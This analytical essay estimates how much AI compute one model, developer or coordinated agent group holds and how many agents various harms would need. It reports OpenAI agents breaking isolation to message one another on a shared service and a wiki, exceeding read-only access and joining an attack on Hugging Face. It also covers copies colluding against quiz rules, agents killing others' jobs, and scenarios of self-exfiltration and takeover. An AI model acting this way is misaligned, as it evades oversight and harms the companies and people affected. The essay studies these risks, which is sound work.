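If κ is 0.5 and a fifth of the agents are lost each time, the chance of success must exceed 40% for the group to grow. A group of ten with a 10% chance would die out, while a group of a thousand with a 50% chance would grow, even though its agents are individually no more capable.

The July incident supports the assumption that agents can achieve more in larger numbers. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The incident doesn't show where the threshold lies for real, defended systems, but it suggests that an inside deployment is more likely than an escaped model to start above it. An escaped model begins with one copy or a few, whereas OpenAI itself launched tens of thousands of agents.

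The case for unnoticed growth relies more on slow human responses than on clever hiding. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. Agents first used the shared service to exchange messages in May, during training, and an internal team saw some of this activity on May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and blocked the known weaknesses. It restarted its cyber tests on July 7. By July 8, agents that had been in training while the earlier message board existed were communicating by a new route.

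*Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical 2026 scenario in which a model inside a large laboratory obtains extra computing power over several weeks through requests that look legitimate, and copies itself to outside clouds. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several of those copies are running and paying for more chips themselves. One obstacle is that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's parameters, according to 80,000 Hours. In May, 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta or xAI. A copy that did get out would also face all the difficulties of earning enough money to keep running.

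OpenAI's own dates indicate how fast a rogue deployment inside the company would have to grow. OpenAI contained the July activity 12 days after the new message board appeared and 69 days after the first message in May. A deployment that started with one rack of GB200s would need to double between six and seven times to reach 1% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet. It would have to double about every two days to do that in 12 days, or about every ten days to do it in 69. To reach half of the fleet in 69 days, it would have to double every five or six days, and researchers would probably notice well before it got there.

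## Should the share be counted per model, per developer or per coordinated group?

The 1,200 agents that misused OpenAI's computing power in July 2026 needed at most 0.025% of the world's AI chips, while the company that ran them had about 11%. Either figure could pass for the share held by "one AI", depending on the unit:

- A model's share counts every instance of one set of weights (the trained parameters), whoever runs it and for whatever purpose.
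- A developer's share counts the fleet that the company directs, including chips that are training other models.
- A coordinated group's share counts only the instances that are working towards one goal and exchanging information.

### Models that other companies run

When a cloud company sells access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through its own service, the chips running a model belong in that model's share. But it makes more sense to count them in the cloud company's share than in the developer's, because the developer may be unable to redirect them.

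Epoch AI counts the chips that run hosted copies of Anthropic's models as part of Anthropic's fleet, because Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. They make up roughly 10% of that fleet. Epoch AI leaves the chips that run Microsoft's hosted copies of OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's fleet, because before 2026 OpenAI paid nothing for those chips and booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales. Including them would increase OpenAI's fleet by up to about 25%.

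The published estimates for the two companies are therefore not quite comparable. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 1.5 times Anthropic's 1.19 million. If both figures covered only chips that the developer directs, Anthropic's would fall to about 1.07 million and the ratio would be 1.6. If both included all hosted copies, OpenAI's would rise to as much as 2.18 million and the ratio to as much as 1.8.

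With open-weight models, nobody directs all the copies. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, can't stop or redirect a copy that someone else has downloaded. Its license for Kimi K2.5, which Willison (2026) quotes, requires large commercial users to display the model's name, but that requirement doesn't let Moonshot control what the copies do. If an open-weight model ran on 2% of the world's chips, split evenly among 1,000 hosts, each host would direct only 0.002%. Hosts can also retrain the model, which changes its weights, so even counting per model requires a rule for how much change makes a new model.

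### One company's share under each unit

The next table applies the three units to OpenAI. Each share is a fraction of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. The hypothetical single model handles half of all inference on OpenAI's models, including inference hosted by Microsoft, and uses a quarter of OpenAI's research chips. The group is 10,000 agents, with 0.3 to 1.4 agents per H100e, the ratio Li and Bye's estimates imply for frontier models.

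| Unit | Calculation (H100e) | Total (H100e) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer: the fleet OpenAI directs | 1.74 million | 1.74 million | 11% |
| The same, plus Microsoft's hosting | 1.74 million × 1.25 | 2.18 million | 14% |
| Model: half of all inference | (0.87 million + 0.44 million) ÷ 2 | 0.65 million | 4% |
| Model: the same, plus a quarter of research chips | 0.65 million + 0.87 million ÷ 4 | 0.87 million | 5% |
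| Group: 10,000 agents | 10,000 ÷ 1.4 to 10,000 ÷ 0.3 | 7,000–33,000 | 0.04–0.2% |

The fleet OpenAI directs is 50 to 250 times as large as what the group needs. That gap is far wider than the uncertainty about the fleet, which would only move the figure in the first row between 8% and 14%. The model's share is the least certain of the three because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its chips among its models.

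### The largest coordinated groups

The group in the table is about the size of the largest one known. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started:

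10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

That equals a year's work for 440 people at 2,000 hours each. It is an upper bound because some of the 10,000 agents joined during the run, when OpenAI moved them over from other problems. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion output tokens, or 41 a second for each of 10,000 agents. Some of those tokens probably came from other groups, which tried different versions of the problem.

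Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes part. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in 2026 at an even rate, it spends about $500 million every 88 hours, so the Navier–Stokes part took something like 1.3% of its computing budget for a period of that length. The true figure could be higher, because the internal model may cost more to run than Astra, or lower, because customer prices include a profit margin.

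The table compares this group with others that people set up deliberately.

| Group | Agents | Time | Agent-hours, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 880,000 |
| Cursor, web browser, January 2026 | Hundreds | One week | 168,000 |
| Anthropic, biological data, September 2026 | About 950 | 21 hours | 20,000 |
| OpenAI, Euler equations, September 2026 | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | 5,000 |

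The second row follows Fortune (2026), which reports that hundreds of agents worked for a week on a browser for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Willison's blog reports "thousands" of agents on the same project, which would raise the limit.

More agents don't produce proportionally more work. In *Agent Swarm*, Moonshot AI advertises up to 300 Kimi agents on one task, but says they finish only about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The Euler result, which concerns fluids without viscosity, took fewer than 100 agents, and OpenAI had listed the problem among the easier ones.

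Groups that nobody planned are harder to measure. Besides the message board of July 2026, investigators found one on a German public wiki, where AI agents had made about 17,000 edits in May and June. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, used the wiki mainly to help one another with their tasks. The number of edits doesn't show how many agents took part.

### Are copies of one model one actor?

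Nearly all of a popular model's instances work for different users and have never exchanged a message. Some people would still count them as one actor, because they have the same weights and therefore the same dispositions. If a situation makes one instance misbehave, it will probably make many others misbehave too.

Copies of the same model make unusually similar choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching another player's answer earned a reward, two copies of one model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When giving different answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27% of the time and people only 4%. Pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies.

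This similarity can let copies break rules together without any agreement. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which copies took a four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes held only two of the answers. The rules forbade sharing answers. The copies could all edit a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could find another's answer only by guessing the exact page title. Nobody had told them that the other players were copies.

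Averaged over five models, copies that lacked an answer found and used another copy's in 17% of cases when two played, 39% when 16 played and 56% when 128 played. Much of this increase is simple probability. If each copy that has the answer has a chance p of posting it under the title that another copy looks up, and h copies have it, then:

chance of finding the answer = 1 − (1 − p)^h

If p is 20%, the chance is 20% with one such copy and 83% with eight, even though no copy is any more willing to cheat. The measured average rose more slowly, partly because some models rarely posted. Behavior in pairs predicted the results for up to 16 copies to within about 2 percentage points. In larger groups, most models colluded more than predicted. For example, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B became more likely to post after reading a page full of other copies' notes.

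The same experiment gives a reason to count by model. Two copies of Gemma chose the same title 64% of the time, and two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so 30% of the time, but a Gemma and a Qwen did so only 5% of the time. In mixed groups, copies mostly found pages made by other copies of the same model, and collusion was lower than the average for unmixed groups.

Shared dispositions don't always favor collusion, though. With 128 copies, the collusion rate ranged from 13% for one model to 93% for another. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in force, but colluded in 55% of cases without it. More capable models didn't collude more. Tan and colleagues tested only fairly small open models in the largest groups, so it is unclear what 128 copies of a frontier model would do.

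The case against treating copies as one actor is that each has its own task and instructions, and no memory in common with the rest. Acting alike isn't the same as acting together, and it can make a group less effective. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents a choice of two servers. In one test, nine agents each had a job left. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so with m requests to A and b to B:

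jobs completed = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

When nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that A was working again, all of them chose A in all 24 trials with the main set of instructions, and they completed only six jobs per trial. Sending seven to A and two to B would have completed eight. Giving each agent a different number, with no advice on how to use it, spread the requests better in two other models. The copies needed something to make them choose differently, which a single planner could have supplied.

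Separate instructions can also turn copies into rivals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had 4 to 16 agents share a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents, each serving one user, achieved 30% of the best possible result even though they could message one another. A single Opus 5 agent serving every user achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Teams of GPT or Qwen agents killed or cut back one another's jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial, but Opus 5 agents never did. Adding a lead agent to direct the rest improved the Claude teams' results at every team size. This suggests that copies can work as one actor if someone organizes them, as OpenAI did in its work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also used its Codex agent there to pass useful ideas between groups.

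The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they know they are dealing with copies of themselves, and it doesn't seem to show a dependable loyalty to copies. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models decide how many of their 10 points to put into a common pool in each round of a game. Telling a model that it was playing against itself changed its average contribution by as much as 4 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. In a follow-up with four real copies, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it had this information and instructions to value the common good. Tan and colleagues found that telling Gemma copies that the others shared their weights raised collusion by 18 points in groups of four, compared with calling them other instances of the same agent. The effect largely disappeared in groups of 16. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment,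 similar information made little difference.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose counting AIs by their goals instead of their weights. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. If both are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one. By this test, copies of a model that pursue only their users' tasks are many actors, while copies that secretly share a long-term goal are one, even before they communicate. The test is harder to apply than counting weights because outsiders can't yet identify an AI's goals reliably.

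### Choosing the unit for a risk

If the concern is a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of work, the share should be counted per model. The count should include hosted and open-weight copies, because the flaw is the same whoever owns the chips. This share measures how much of the world's AI computing power the flaw could affect at once, but not how much could be used in a coordinated way. A developer that discovers the flaw can stop the copies it runs itself, but it may need cloud companies' help to stop the copies they host.

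The developer's share suits questions about what a company's leaders could do with its chips, or what an AI system could do if it took over the software that assigns those chips. This total should include copies hosted by cloud companies only if those companies cooperate.

For a rogue deployment, the group's share shows how much computing power it has now, and the model's share helps show how far it could spread by recruiting other copies. If the group consists of one model:

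group's share = model's share × part that can communicate × part that joins

The last factor is the least certain, because copying quiz answers is a much smaller step than joining a plan to escape human control. A developer can reduce the middle factor without giving up any chips by isolating its agents, but isolation can fail, as OpenAI's did in July.

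## How large a share would a system need to be dangerous?

A rogue group with 0.02% of the world's AI chips could be harmless or disastrous, depending on how many instances its plan requires. Some people think the scarcity of chips will keep such groups from doing great harm. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Harm on a large scale needs many instances of an AI system.
2. Every instance needs chips.
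3. The chips are already in use, and the people who pay for them will defend them.
4. So a system can run only a limited number of instances, which limits the danger from it.

Writers on the subject have mostly defended parts of this argument. *Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could run at first, where AGI means a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. It predicts that if only a few could run, the world just after AGI would be "virtually unchanged". It also argues that a developer probably couldn't add to its chips easily, because competition between firms or countries "will crowd out compute". Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers reach human-level ability by using more computing power on each task, high running costs will "blunt the immediate impact".

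Neither *Counting AGIs* nor Ord concludes that AI is safe. The paper predicts sudden change everywhere if copies turn out to be cheap. Ord hopes researchers will have time to study the first human-level systems and show them to world leaders before these systems transform society.

### Does large-scale harm need large numbers?

In an essay for Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky agrees that numbers bring power, but sees this as a reason to worry. He assumes that AIs are no more intelligent than people and coordinate against humanity. The 300 million copies he imagines would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. With more chips and more efficient software, there could soon be billions of copies.

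The copies would then need servers that people couldn't switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit or threaten people who could rent property for them, or fake a company's records so that the copies seemed to be doing the company's work. They could develop weapons from a secure base or take control of other people's.

The weak part of this argument is the step from having many AIs to having a secure base, which Karnofsky admits is speculative. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 0.5 to 2.5 million agents, roughly the number of people in the US armed forces, but this did not make OpenAI a military power. The argument also depends on AIs having the full range of human skills, which current models lack.

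The number of AIs would matter less if AI became far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky also summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older argument that such a system could invent weapons and manipulate people even if there were few copies of it. Chip scarcity therefore matters most if AI stays near human level for years. *Counting AGIs* calls such a period an "AI coldsnap" and suggests that a technical plateau, a government pause or a war over Taiwan could cause one.

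Breaking into computers already takes few agents. In Palisade's tests, a single model could copy itself onto a vulnerable server, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI agents had attempted exploits on its own website. But these abilities don't seem to have caused a wave of successful attacks so far. Epoch AI data cited by Stewart shows that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

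Replacing human labor would take far more agents. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Matching those workers' hours would take about 24 million agents running nonstop, which would use between 14% and 70% of all the AI hardware that Li and Bye expect manufacturers to ship from 2025 through 2027. Matching the hours of the world's 5 billion people of working age would take 7 to 36 times those total shipments.

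Hours worked are only a rough guide to output. 01.me claims that AI workers can produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people, but says they are no faster at operating ordinary desktop software, where they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Even the tenfold figure may be too high, because 01.me's AI worker uses only about as many tokens a day as Epoch AI's median estimate for doing one person's work.

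The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think AI would need a very large role in the economy before it could take over. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil said that AIs could probably take over once they drove most of the economy, if they somehow all coordinated. Besiroglu added that AIs would do much better using existing markets and supply chains than setting up on an island. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes a related argument by Erdil and a colleague that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy rather than from speeding up research. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, one developer's fleet of chips would be far too small for a takeover, and so would any territory an AI system could seize early.

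### What are extra copies worth?

A system with a larger share of the chips can run more copies of itself, but the copies may not all be able to work effectively in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overlook this limit by assuming that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

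Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. In simplified form:

effective researchers = the smaller of (researchers available, researchers that current tools can coordinate)

Two bottlenecks limit how much more chips can speed up AI research. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments at once but can't shorten each one. Virtual researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine them. If current tools could coordinate only 100,000 virtual researchers, a developer that increased their number to a million would gain nothing until it had better tools.

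What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how fast the tools for coordination improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, progress can accelerate explosively, as the standard models predict.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, research may speed up once without continuing to accelerate.

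Nobody knows which case is right. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. AI agents have some advantages over human researchers, since new copies can start with everything that existing copies know, and they won't leave to found a competitor. But current copies think too much alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

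Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from existing data that parallel agents help more with speed than with harder problems. At OpenAI, the number of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Moonshot AI's claim that 300 agents finish a task 4.5 times as fast as one also implies steep diminishing returns. Both can be fitted to the same simple curve:

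gain in output = (increase in agents or tokens)^α

Moonshot's figures give an α of about 0.26, so ten times as many agents would work 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI's figures give about 0.1, so ten times as many tokens would be associated with only 25% more experiments. The OpenAI comparison is less reliable because experiments also need chips and the agents did other work. Large groups can sometimes solve very hard problems, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents did with Navier–Stokes, though it isn't clear how many of them were necessary.

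These limits apply much less to work that divides into separate jobs. Ten times as many agents could try to defraud roughly ten times as many people, or probe ten times as many companies for security flaws. A larger share of the chips is therefore likely to increase repetitive harms like these more than it helps with a single difficult project, such as inventing a new weapon.

A system could also use its chips to run a few instances that think for much longer. Ord notes that someone could use 100,000 times the normal amount of computing on a small number of important tasks. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

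10^(0.7 × 5) ≈ 3,000

The result would resemble using a model with about 3,000 times as much pre-training, if the method kept working at that scale. Many current methods plateau sooner. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supported only 5 to 25 such instances, but a count of 25 would badly understate what the system could do.

### How tightly do chips limit numbers?

Every instance does need chips, and so might each improvement in ability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the capabilities that software could provide from those that the available hardware can run. In its illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective computing power as AGI, and the available supply grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28%. If headroom is the supply divided by what AGI needs, the wait for enough hardware is:

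years = ln(100 ÷ headroom) ÷ growth rate

The wait would be about 18 years with no headroom (a ratio of 1), and about nine if the supply were already ten times what AGI needed. But this example assumes much slower growth than the current rate. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, even a developer with no headroom would wait less than five years, provided its share stayed constant.

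Scarcity also becomes less of a limit as chips and models improve. Li found 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity. At that rate, a harm that required 10% of the world's chips one year would require only about 2% the next, if the agents needed were no more demanding. Any threshold expressed as a share of the chips will therefore soon be out of date.

### When owners hand over the chips willingly

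The people who pay for chips will probably defend them against theft, but they have good reason to run a profitable AI system on them. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of increasing the number of AIs, because it is profitable. AIs with the goal of taking over could behave well for years while companies ran more and more of them and gave them more important jobs.

Li and Bye's figures suggest how strong the incentive is. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye estimate that the planned hardware could bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year with only 20% of it serving paying customers at current prices. They warn that demand may not grow fast enough to prevent a glut of agents.

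A glut of chips would also weaken the argument from scarcity, because idle chips are easier to rent. Karnofsky considers an extreme case in which people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", since one escaped AI could rent the unused machines and multiply. Chips are scarce mainly when most of them are already in use, possibly to run AIs.

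Running costs affect how fast this could happen. According to Ord, earlier trends suggested that the first human-level systems would cost much less than human workers, so their owners could use the profits to rent chips for more copies. If those systems cost more than the workers they replaced, owners would have little reason to add copies until costs fell.

Still, giving a model more chips doesn't give it control over them. The chips run the tasks that customers and staff choose, and many belong to rival developers. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubted that a billion copies of GPT-5 running at once would add up to "a single coherent" superintelligence. Erdil likewise questions whether AIs form a natural group, and asks why young people don't unite against everyone else. Erdil also thinks AIs already receiving almost all the economy's income would gain little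 by seizing the rest.

Karnofsky replies that rivalry between AI companies won't help if their AIs are willing to cooperate against people. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, made a related point about the conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés had to fight off a Spanish fleet sent to arrest him, and the Native Americans still lost. Karnofsky and Patel both assume that the AIs want power over people, and Erdil saw little evidence of that in the models of 2025. Chip scarcity can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what AIs would do with chips they already had.

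### Numbers needed and numbers attainable

The next table compares six harms, or the amounts of labor behind them, with three deployments of frontier-model agents:

- **Rented:** $100 million a year spent on H200s, enough for about 600 to 2,700 agents.
- **Internal:** 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, enough for about 5,000 to 24,000.
- **Redirected:** that whole fleet, enough for 0.5 to 2.5 million.

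"Yes" means that a deployment could run the required number of agents, not that they would succeed.

| Harm or amount of labor | Agents needed | Basis | Rented | Internal | Redirected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break into a poorly defended server | 1 | Tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack one company, as in July 2026 | 700 | One incident | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Match the hours of 10,000 AI researchers | 2,400 | Rough headcount | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
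| Attack 20 companies at once | 14,000 | Guess | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Match the hours of US knowledge workers | 24 million | Rough headcount | No | No | No |
| Reach the population Karnofsky imagines | 300 million | Guess | No | No | No |

Fewer than 700 agents might have been enough for the July attack, and the guess for 20 companies is just 20 times that number. There is no comparable number for holding territory, which depends at least as much on human allies, robots and weapons as on chips.

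The row for AI researchers leaves out the computing power needed for their experiments. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the leading company uses 35% of its computing power for experiments and 6% to run the AI researchers. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025, more than 400 times what the rented deployment would have. A rogue group could therefore match a frontier laboratory's number of researchers and still have too little computing power for experiments to compete with its research.

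Models that take less compute to run would change several of the answers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rented deployment could run about 30,000 agents, enough for the 20 attacks. The redirected fleet could run about 28 million, enough to work as many hours as American knowledge workers do, though probably not to match the quality of much of their work.

Even Karnofsky's 300 million may not stay out of reach for long. A developer with a quarter of the chips installed in September 2026 could have run 2.3 to 11 million frontier-model agents. If it kept that share, the time it would take to reach 300 million is:

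years = ln(300 million ÷ agents now) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

It would get there between early 2030 and late 2031 at 2.6-fold growth a year, or between late 2028 and late 2029 at the 4.6-fold growth that Li found for agent capacity. Both calculations assume that the chip industry can sustain its current growth and that human-level agents will need no more computing power than today's agents.
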